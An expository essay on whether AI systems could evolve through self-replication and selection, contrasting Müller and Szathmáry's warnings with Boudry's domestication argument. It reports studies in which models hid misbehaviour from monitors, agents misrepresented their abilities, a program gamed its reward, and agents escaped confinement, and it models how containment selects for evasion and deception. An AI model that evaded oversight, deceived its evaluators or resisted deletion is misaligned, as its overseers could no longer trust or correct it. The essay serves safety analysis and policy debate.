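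Developers already use evolution as a tool. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes examples in which they apply repeated rounds of variation and selection to whole models and to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. People set up the process and can stop it, so this is still domestication, which Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario. In their ecosystem scenario, selection is blind, and systems copy themselves in an open environment where the best copiers spread.

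Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to tell whether a system is becoming evolvable. They would check five properties:

- it can start new copies of itself;
- its instructions, memories or code carry over to those copies;
- something changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
- something rewards some variants over others, such as test scores or sales;
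- it can act on the outside world, for instance by renting computers.

A chatbot that keeps no memory of past conversations and cannot start another copy of itself fails the test, however capable it is. An agent comes much closer to passing if it saves what it has learned, rewrites its own instructions and can rent a server. The difference may lie entirely in the software around the model, so a safety evaluation of the model alone could miss it.

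Evolvable AI would not have to be very intelligent to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The researchers also argue that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need to survive. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that everything depends on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves and call for regulation before the danger is certain.

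### Why it could evolve faster than organisms

Generations of software can be much shorter than generations of animals, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also describes differences in how improvements arise and spread. One advantage, which Moravec pointed out, is that copies of a trained machine keep its training, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at the forge. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, applies the term to the first stage of training a language model, in which the model absorbs common patterns of human writing and so inherits from people, as Moravec expected.

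AI systems could also take useful parts from unrelated systems, as bacteria do when they pick up genes from their neighbours, including genes for antibiotic resistance. According to an article in Stuff, a language model might go further by predicting which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, and then finding code that provides them. Finally, a system that can write software could improve its design on purpose rather than by chance.

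Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly these processes work after the environment changes. If behaviour is fixed at birth, a population has to wait for its best-adapted members to multiply, which can take arbitrarily long when they start out rare. Inherited learning removes that wait. Adaptation is fastest in systems that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided they learn well enough.

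Testing more variants brings diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so testing 100 variants instead of 10 about doubles the gain, and doubling it again takes 10,000. On harder problems, the gain levels off.

How fast evolvable AI would change also depends on which part of it evolves. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes. An agent could edit its instructions that quickly, but retraining a very large model takes weeks or months and a great deal of hardware. Evolution would therefore probably be fastest in prompts, memories, tools and small add-ons to a model.

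### Why containment can select for evasion

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control how evolvable AI reproduces will select most strongly for traits that help the AI escape control. In the same way, antibiotics and pesticides kill susceptible bacteria and insects and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

If every rogue AI system turns into ten each day and defenders delete 99% of them, the population shrinks by 90% a day on average, and a million systems will almost certainly be gone within ten days. But if one system hides better, so that defenders delete only 80% of its copies, its numbers double each day on average and reach about a thousand after ten days. Hiding gives it an advantage only because defenders are deleting systems.

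The authors conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI must be absolute and complete. The example does not quite support this. If the defenders deleted more than 90% of every variant's copies, every variant would die out, even though some copies escaped each day. Smallpox disappeared although vaccination never reached everyone, partly because the virus produced no variant that could evade the vaccine. Control has to be good enough to prevent the growth of every variant that arises. This is still a demanding standard for systems that might look for weaknesses on purpose.

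The authors add that breeding AI for intelligence may make it harder to control. Farmers have bred cattle for meat and milk, which have little to do with a cow's ability to escape, and thousands of years of breeding have made livestock easier to manage. AI developers select for problem-solving, which could also help a system deceive them. Greater intelligence need not weaken control, since shepherds have bred sheepdogs to be both clever and obedient. But a developer may be unable to tell whether an AI system is obedient or only behaves well during tests, whereas a shepherd can easily see whether a dog obeys.

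The training of individual models provides some evidence of this. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models when their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The penalty acted only on misbehaviour that people could see, so it had a similar effect to an imperfect filter, although no rival systems were competing to reproduce.

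### A possible major transition

Müller and colleagues warn that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) for changes that created a new way of passing on information or a new kind of individual. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged to form complex cells, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such changes in nearly four billion years.

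Evolvable AI could reasonably be called a new way of passing on information, since it would combine exact copying with deliberate design and need no human mind to carry the result. It fits the other part of the definition, the formation of a new kind of individual, less well. New kinds of individual usually appeared when things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as a whole, as the cells of an animal do. Machines that merely replaced people would not have joined with them in this way.

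In the institute's announcement, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Earlier major transitions in evolution are better evidence for domination than for replacement. Bacteria are still everywhere, billions of years after more complex cells appeared. Some of their relatives survive inside our cells as mitochondria, which supply energy and can no longer live independently. Applied to the rise of AI, the term "major transition" describes how much evolution would change and does not predict what would happen to people.

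### The mathematics of selection

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London works out what selection would do if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris begins with two standard results from biology.

The Price equation, named after the American scientist George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In words, the change equals the effect of selection plus the average difference between parents and their offspring. In symbols:

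Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + Σ pₙ (z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here *z* is the trait and *f* is fitness, the number of offspring or copies an individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the last term, zₙ is the trait in parents of type *n*, z′ₙ is its average among their offspring, and pₙ is the share of all offspring that have parents of that type.

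Fisher's fundamental theorem, named after the British statistician Ronald Fisher, is a special case. If the trait is fitness itself and offspring exactly resemble their parents, the last term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how much individuals differ, so the equation becomes:

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. It keeps rising until every member of the population is equally fit.

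Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in use belong to a new variant that leaves 1.1 copies for every copy an ordinary system leaves. The ratio of new systems to ordinary ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% each generation, so after *t* generations it is 1.1ᵗ / 99. The new variant becomes the majority once 1.1ᵗ exceeds 99, which happens after 49 generations. Its share is about 10% after 25 generations, about 52% after 49, about 93% after 75, and more than 99% after 97.

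Fisher's theorem explains why the takeover is fastest in the middle. When nearly all the systems are of one kind, they differ little in fitness, so selection raises average fitness slowly. Average fitness rises about 24 times as fast when the two kinds are equally common as it does at the start. With human generations of 25 years, 49 generations would take over 1,200 years, compared with seven weeks at one generation a day.

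### When machines design their successors

Fisher's theorem requires offspring to resemble their parents exactly. Animal mutations are mostly small, so the last term of the Price equation is usually small, though it is often negative because more mutations do harm than good. An AI system might design a successor very different from itself, in which case this term, whether positive or negative, could outweigh the effect of selection.

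Harris represents all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program leads to the successors it might design. People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, which sets the program's fitness, but they do not control what it designs. His model therefore describes domestication, at least at the start.

Average fitness can fall in this model. If each program designs only one possible successor, which is half as fit as its designer, then all the programs in a generation are identical, so selection has no effect and fitness declines towards zero. Harris admits that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design worse successors, but a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards a better design.

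A program's immediate fitness is therefore a poor guide to its long-term success. Harris uses the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply each generation over the very long run. If one program has *Z(s)* descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as *s* grows.

One program might leave three successors, each of which leaves one, and so on. Another might leave only one successor, but that successor and all later descendants leave 1.2 on average. The second family is larger from the eighth generation on, and its share of the population then approaches 100%. Its lineage exponent is 1.2, while the first family's is 1. In the long run, selection favours programs that are good at designing good designers, and a test of present performance may not detect this ability.

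Early design choices can also be impossible to undo. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1. Each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the change in fitness halves with each generation. If the first change is a decrease, no later descendant can get back to 1, because the remaining changes are too small. Only programs reached by an unbroken series of improvements keep a lasting share of the population, and their fitness approaches 2.

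Harris then looks for a condition that guarantees rising fitness. He supposes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies like itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program can reach. The locked copies preserve each good design even if its other successors are worse, and the best of them eventually outgrow everything else. Similarly, a developer might keep every earlier version of a program running unchanged beside its successors.

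The guarantee is weaker if each program has only a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Average fitness may then rise and fall forever, although its long-run geometric average cannot drop below η times the maximum. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not eliminate bad designs, because a very successful new program can vastly outnumber all the older copies, and many of its own successors may be failures.

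### Why selection can favour deception

High fitness is good for people only if the fittest programs are also the most useful. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. He assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the highest possible total, which it can reach only by maximising both capability and deception.

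Suppose capability can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 8, and an equally capable one that deceives as well as possible has a fitness of 10. The deceptive program has a 25% advantage, so if 1% of a population were deceptive programs of this kind and the rest were the honest kind, the deceptive ones would be the majority after 21 generations. This would happen even though the evaluators were trying to choose the most useful programs. People can therefore breed deceptive machines by accident while they still control how machines reproduce.

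The conclusion depends on deception raising a program's fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and refused to copy them, deception would lower fitness and selection would remove it. Deception might also use up resources that a program needs for its work, contrary to the assumption that deception and performance evolve independently.

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, so that a program cannot gain by flattering a human judge. A program can still exploit mistakes in the test. Hendrycks describes one that was supposed to win a boat race but earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled, hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and never finished. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's speed model, when the test measures the wrong thing, a system that searches through more variants reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, even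 as its scores improve.

High average fitness also does not rule out disaster. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be catastrophic even if almost every program in the population were good.

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. The AI systems in it do not communicate, form alliances or respond to what people do. They also never merge or borrow each other's code, so the model omits one of the main reasons Müller and colleagues give for expecting fast evolution. Each program's fitness is fixed, whereas in practice a deceptive system might do well at first and then badly once evaluators had learned to recognise its tricks.

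The theorems also describe what happens after an unlimited number of generations, not how soon it happens. If deception gave programs an advantage of only 1%, deceptive programs would need 462 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That would take only about fifteen months at one generation a day, but 231 years at two generations a year, which would give evaluators plenty of time to improve their methods.

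## The view that machines will stay domesticated

People choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, and breeders have mostly produced tame animals. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, uses this comparison to argue against Hendrycks. It accepts that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, but denies that this is enough to make them selfish. Which traits evolve depends on who controls reproduction, and people still control the reproduction of AI.

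### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles a textbook case. They include how accurately traits are copied, whether small changes in design cause small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild finches would score high on all of these. Empires are a marginal case. One may outgrow another because of its own strengths, but empires have no clearly defined offspring.

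Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems do not closely fit the textbook case of natural selection. Companies copy features from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers also make large leaps and sometimes start from scratch. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

Only the last difference, the choice of what to keep, is reassuring, since borrowing and large leaps could both make evolution faster. Boudry and Friederich also consider it the most important. Even if variations arise at random, an intelligent selector can determine which traits spread.

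### Dogs and the control of reproduction

Domestication depends on who controls reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because people have often killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. These dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, so they met Lewontin's conditions while evolving away from selfishness.

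Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI systems will undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts the traits that blind selection tends to produce. The criticism shows that selfishness cannot be inferred directly from Lewontin's conditions, but it does not refute Hendrycks's separate argument that competition will push companies to choose ruthless systems.

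Boudry and Friederich answer that argument with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate the industry. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

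They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well. But breeders knew nothing of DNA either, and they sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes. The comparison with airlines works best where customers suffer the harm themselves and can see who caused it. If an AI system helps its owner but harms a stranger, the owner has less reason to replace it.

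A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction.

### Why feral AI would still be dangerous

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost that control. They expect that after many generations of unsupervised competition, AI systems would seek resources and resist being switched off. Tierra, a computer simulation in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processing time, is a small-scale precedent. Boudry notes that such experiments have produced parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races, but that all of these were safely confined.

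However, machines that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. A sufficiently intelligent system might plan its own successors, as engineers do now. Boudry and Friederich take this as a reason to expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows. They may be right, but people could still lose control to machines that planned their own evolution.

### A test case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

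Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI research is "edging closer" to their ecosystem scenario. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

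Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and a body of code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The run begins with one simple agent and repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
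3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on faults in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. These features also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had not been used in the run. With it, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

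Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so the path to a better design included temporary declines, as Harris suggested it might. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent instead of the whole archive.

As Boudry points out, people set the fitness criterion. The researchers chose the tests that largely decided which agents reproduced, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They also ran in isolated environments with time limits. By the usual biological standard, the agents were domesticated, however inventive they were. But controlling the criterion does not guarantee a good result. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, yet warn that if the tests leave out safety, self-modification could worsen misalignment over generations.

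Some other systems give machines more of the design work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole family of agents is, an idea close to Harris's lineage exponent. Such agents would stay domesticated unless they also gained control of the tests or the copying.

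### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's commentary on *Evolvable AI*, along with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry gave a longer version of his case in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answered the reply in *What Does AI Want?*.

The first disagreement is over Müller and colleagues' claim that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, may weaken human control. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for skill for decades. These computers now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before.

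Chess computers show that one kind of ability can grow without any loss of control, but a chess program has no information about the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that chess programs lack situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what they are and how people trained them. They also report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have it. Controlling a system with that understanding is harder, and chess provides no evidence about whether people could do it.

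In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry accepts this, but says breeders managed for thousands of years by judging animals the same way.

AI systems differ from dogs in that one system can be copied exactly, many times. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, but a million copies doing ten tasks a day each would cause about ten disasters daily. A dog breeder can also miss a rare fault, but a single dog does much less damage, and its puppies are not exact copies of it.

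### Many breeders or an ecology?

Boudry and Friederich may seem to assume that someone is in charge. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can download, alter and copy an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Companies may select for obedience, but online platforms may then select for systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries for systems good at attacking. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecology than animal husbandry.

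Boudry replies that domestication has rarely been centrally directed. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties through separate, often unconscious decisions. He also argues that people with different aims will breed different kinds of AI, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If criminals breed harmful systems, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, just as tobacco companies were responsible for making cigarettes addictive.

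Boudry is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind, but selectors can still produce traits that none of them intended. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), using populations of twenty AI agents that were based on the same model and differed only in their system prompts.

In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500, so agents had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or small piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of a profitable agent's prompt. The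 agents never learned the rules or their results.

Where mistakes cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where only tokens cost money, average use per agent fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Models calculate better when they write out their working, so selecting for short answers made wrong answers more common. The successful prompts included "You are a silent calculator". In a third group, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though that change could have been due to chance. Random rewording therefore does not explain the fall to 10%.

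This was still domestication, because people wrote the rules. But nobody asked for wrong answers, and the agents had no selfish motives or plans. The experiment used only one model, and real customers would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result is most relevant to work that customers cannot or do not bother to check.

### Where deception comes from

Müller and colleagues also say that language models already show deceptive abilities, which makes it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models are mostly imitating the human-written text they learned from. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. Deception would count as evolved only if deceptive systems had outcompeted honest ones over many generations. He sees pressure against deception, since companies retrain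 models that behave deceptively.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction with inherited variation. They are right that the origin of the deception makes no difference to the immediate harm, but it does affect how the deception is likely to develop. Imitated deception should appear mainly in situations that resemble the stories a model learned from, while evolved deception should get better at passing whatever tests people use.

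In his later essay, Boudry argues that models do not really deceive. A moth has misleading wing markings because the genes for them spread by fooling predators, but he says a deployed model's propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his point about retraining. If companies retrain the models they catch deceiving people and keep the ones they don't catch, successful deception does affect which models have successors.

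Boudry and Friederich also called one version of the worry circular, because an AI system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish. Harris's model avoids this circularity because its programs don't need motives; they only need to differ in how good they look to the people choosing between them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can reward deception. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Each agent adapted individually, so the study did not show deception building up through inheritance.

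### What malware shows

Boudry expects that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He also accepts that attempts to delete it would favour the variants hardest to delete. But he predicts a long arms race, not a catastrophe, and cites computer viruses as the closest precedent. A new virus can spread until defenders learn to recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition. Even so, computer viruses have not caused a truly catastrophic outcome in decades.

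Malware is a weaker precedent than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, because the viruses copy themselves without variation. Human programmers have made the important improvements. The history of malware therefore shows that defenders can keep up with other people, but not that they could keep up with software that improves through its own evolution.

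Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is generally true, but a chytrid fungus has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can live on many other species. He also mentions that early humans exterminated several species of large animals. He thinks feral AI would be less successful because it would face domesticated AI systems instead of slow-witted prey. His confidence about containment therefore depends on his argument about domestication, since the defenders would need obedient AI systems at least as capable as the feral ones.

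### Precaution and measurable thresholds

Müller and colleagues argue that governments should act before the evidence is complete. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues say the only acceptable course is to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that models have already copied themselves in experiments, which could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

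Boudry objects that caution can also kill people. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he allows that a narrower rule might be justified for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, so it is more modest than the conclusion Müller and colleagues draw from it. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would probably cost little, because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. But their call for absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, taken literally, would rule out open-weight models, and such a costly measure needs stronger evidence.

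Rana and Singh, whose letter appeared eight days after the reply, propose something between the two. Developers of high-impact agents would assess the five properties that make a system evolvable and keep lineage records of each version's prompts, memories, tools and add-ons. They could not release agents that rent cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised. Each variant would carry a revocable signature and have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

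The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how this might work. It clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but the surrounding program controls the copying and the agents have little access to the outside world. An assessor could classify it as domesticated and still identify the two restrictions that must stay in place. The letter proposes thresholds but gives no figures for how much inheritance or variation is too much. The proposal would also do little to stop a criminal who ran an open-weight model and ignored the rules.

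### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that breeding and blind selection produce different results, that blind selection of AI would be dangerous, and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close AI is to escaping domestication and how much damage it would do if it escaped.

By Boudry and Friederich's standard, AI agents that escape are not feral unless they also control their own reproduction. For evolution to follow, their copies must also inherit differences that affect how well they spread. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader of Boudry's essay replied that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed, but the escape alone did not meet Boudry and Friederich's standard.

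The clearest evidence against Boudry would be deception or resistance to shutdown that kept increasing across successive AI generations even though developers were selecting against it. That would show domestication failing before any system escaped. His view would be much stronger if those traits stayed rare as systems became more capable and more aware of their situation, including in tests they could not recognise as tests. Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose would let researchers distinguish a trait that builds up through inheritance from one that each new model picks up in training.

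## The view that technology directs its own evolution

Boudry and his critics argue about who selects AI systems. Other writers think that technology evolves as a whole and that nobody selects its general course. In their view, inventors and buyers decide the details, but the main inventions would have appeared in much the same order no matter who was alive. If so, thinking machines were bound to appear eventually, and people could influence only what kind they were.

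### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, an American writer who co-founded the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "technium" for all technology as one self-reinforcing system. He includes laws, institutions and art as well as machines. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007), he compares individual technologies to species and the technium to their ecosystem. He counts six kingdoms of living things and proposes the technium as a seventh, because it too builds up complexity while always on the edge of collapse.

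Kelly points out that technologies, unlike species, almost never go extinct. About five thousand Americans still chip flint arrowheads, making perhaps a million a year, and owners of antique steam cars can buy new valves. These technologies survive in a loose sense, since hobbyists keep them going much as zoos keep animals that have lost their habitat.

Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010) argues that the technium, his name for the whole system of technology, tends to develop in certain directions whatever people want from it. In an essay of the same name on his website, The Technium, he lists these as greater diversity, specialisation, complexity, energy efficiency and beauty, along with ever faster evolution. Every technology depends on others. Electricity needs mines or dams, for example, and factories need farms. Kelly thinks these connections push the system in some directions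 more than others. Because physics also limits what works, he expects any civilisation in the galaxy that discovers nuclear power to settle on the same few designs.

In a 2011 review of the book for *American Scientist*, the historian of technology David Nye found the list arbitrary. He wrote that one could argue just as plausibly that technology wants to dominate or eliminate people. The list is also hard to test, because Kelly says that technologies tend to become more complex but that many will get simpler, so examples of either kind are consistent with his claim.

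Kelly compares the technium to a child who will eventually leave home, and thinks people should give it good values and then let go. He does not predict that machines will displace people. He also thinks more technology is good in itself because it gives people more choices.

### Teilhard's directed evolution

An earlier account of this kind came from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. He believed human thought had formed a new layer around the planet, the noosphere, as living things had formed the biosphere. Prosocial World's *What does it mean to be human* explains that he imagined "grains of thought" joining on ever larger scales until they became a single global consciousness, which he called the Omega Point. He believed technology helped them join, and according to Motherboard's *The priest who believed in God and the singularity*, he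 saw books, machines and roads as extensions of the noosphere.

Teilhard's view depended on evolution having a direction. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he says each group of species must evolve along prescribed lines. He calls this orthogenesis, a set orientation that offsets the effect of chance on heredity.

Kelly's account has the same outline, tracing rising complexity from the Big Bang through life and mind to technology. *Big Systems*, a page on his website, adds that technology may reflect the divine as much as nature does. Teilhard's faith gave him a reason to expect a final destination, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Kelly argues for a direction without a destination, so his case has to rest on the history of technology.

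### Arthur's combinations

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, proposes a mechanism for how technology evolves, whereas Kelly mostly describes trends. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit* (2009), which summarises his book *The Nature of Technology*, he accepts that variation and selection explain how helicopters and mobile phones improve. But nobody arrived at the jet engine by making small changes to a piston engine. Arthur argues that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and that some of the results become parts for later inventions.

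His example in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) is the laser printer. The line printers of the early 1970s were in effect typewriters driven by computers, and could not print images or change the size of the letters. Gary Starkweather of Xerox replaced them with a combination of three things that already existed:

- xerography, the process inside a photocopier, in which light removes static charge from parts of a drum and powder sticks to the pattern that remains;
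- the laser, whose narrow beam can draw such a pattern directly on the drum;
- the computer, which steers the beam.

Each of these had parts and ancestors of its own. Arthur's other source of novelty is the capture of natural phenomena, which is needed because no rearrangement of flint and obsidian would produce a magnetic resonance scanner. The scanner depends on how certain atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field, and people needed earlier instruments to discover and use that behaviour.

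Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer. Their program began with one simple circuit, called a NAND, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 1. It wired copies together at random and compared the results with a list of useful functions. Whenever a circuit performed one of them, the program kept it as a new building block. After about 250,000 steps, the program had produced an adder for eight-digit binary numbers.

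Random guessing would never have found the adder. It has 16 inputs, which allow 65,536 patterns, and 9 outputs, which allow 512 answers to each pattern. A circuit with that many inputs and outputs could therefore behave in 512^65,536 ways, a number with more than 177,000 digits. The program succeeded because simpler circuits were useful along the way. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits did not appear.

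Studies of real inventions support the importance of combination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) examined US patents and found that combining technologies had been the major driver of invention. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from historical data in three fields. The patent study identified technologies by the patent office's classification codes, which describe inventions in terms of recognised categories and so may make them look more like combinations than they are.

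Arthur says that his mechanism, combining existing technologies, is not Darwin's, but the two are closer than that suggests, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection allow new variants to differ greatly from old ones. Combination explains where large novelties come from, but some process of selection must still determine which of them spread. Ten components make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so as technology grows, people can try a shrinking share of what they could build.

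In the simulation, Arthur and Polak supplied the list of useful functions, so the direction came from them. Arthur himself says that technology creates itself only through human agency, as a coral reef does through small organisms. His earlier work in economics also counts against the idea that technology follows a fixed course. If cars arrive on an island with no traffic laws, each driver has a reason to use whichever side of the road most others use, and a few chance decisions at the start determine which side everyone uses from then on. Arthur thinks the QWERTY keyboard became standard this way.

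### Blackmore's third replicator

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore goes further and argues that technology has given rise to a new replicator. In *Temes* (2010), she starts with genes, which built animals as vehicles for their own copying. Humans became good at imitation and so began to copy memes, Dawkins's word for songs, skills, stories and whatever else people copy from one another. People have now built computers, which copy digital information. She called this information "temes", and later "tremes". In a follow-up comment for the National Humanities Center (2010), she defined a teme as information that machines, not counting humans, copy, vary and select.

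Many scholars of culture reject the concept of memes. Blackmore lists their objections, including that memes have no clear boundaries and that people reconstruct an idea in their own way instead of copying it accurately. Neither objection applies to digital files, which have definite beginnings and ends and which computers copy without error. Temes are therefore better candidates for replicators than memes.

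It is doubtful whether machines do the selecting. Blackmore conceded in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but offered search engines as an early exception because they choose and combine pages by their own rules. However, search results aren't passed on unless someone copies them. The self-rewriting agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to her definition, though people chose the tests used to evaluate them. On the internet, language models now write a good deal of text, ranking software determines who sees it, and developers train later models on some of it, though the ranking software mostly responds to what people click on.

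Blackmore expects temes to use more and more energy while people matter less and less. In a reply to a reader, she suggested that people might end up supplying energy, much as mitochondria did inside larger cells. She also wrote that nobody can control a vast dynamic process from the inside. That claim is too strong, because dog breeders are part of the living world and have still controlled the evolution of dogs.

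### Ellul and Winner on loss of control

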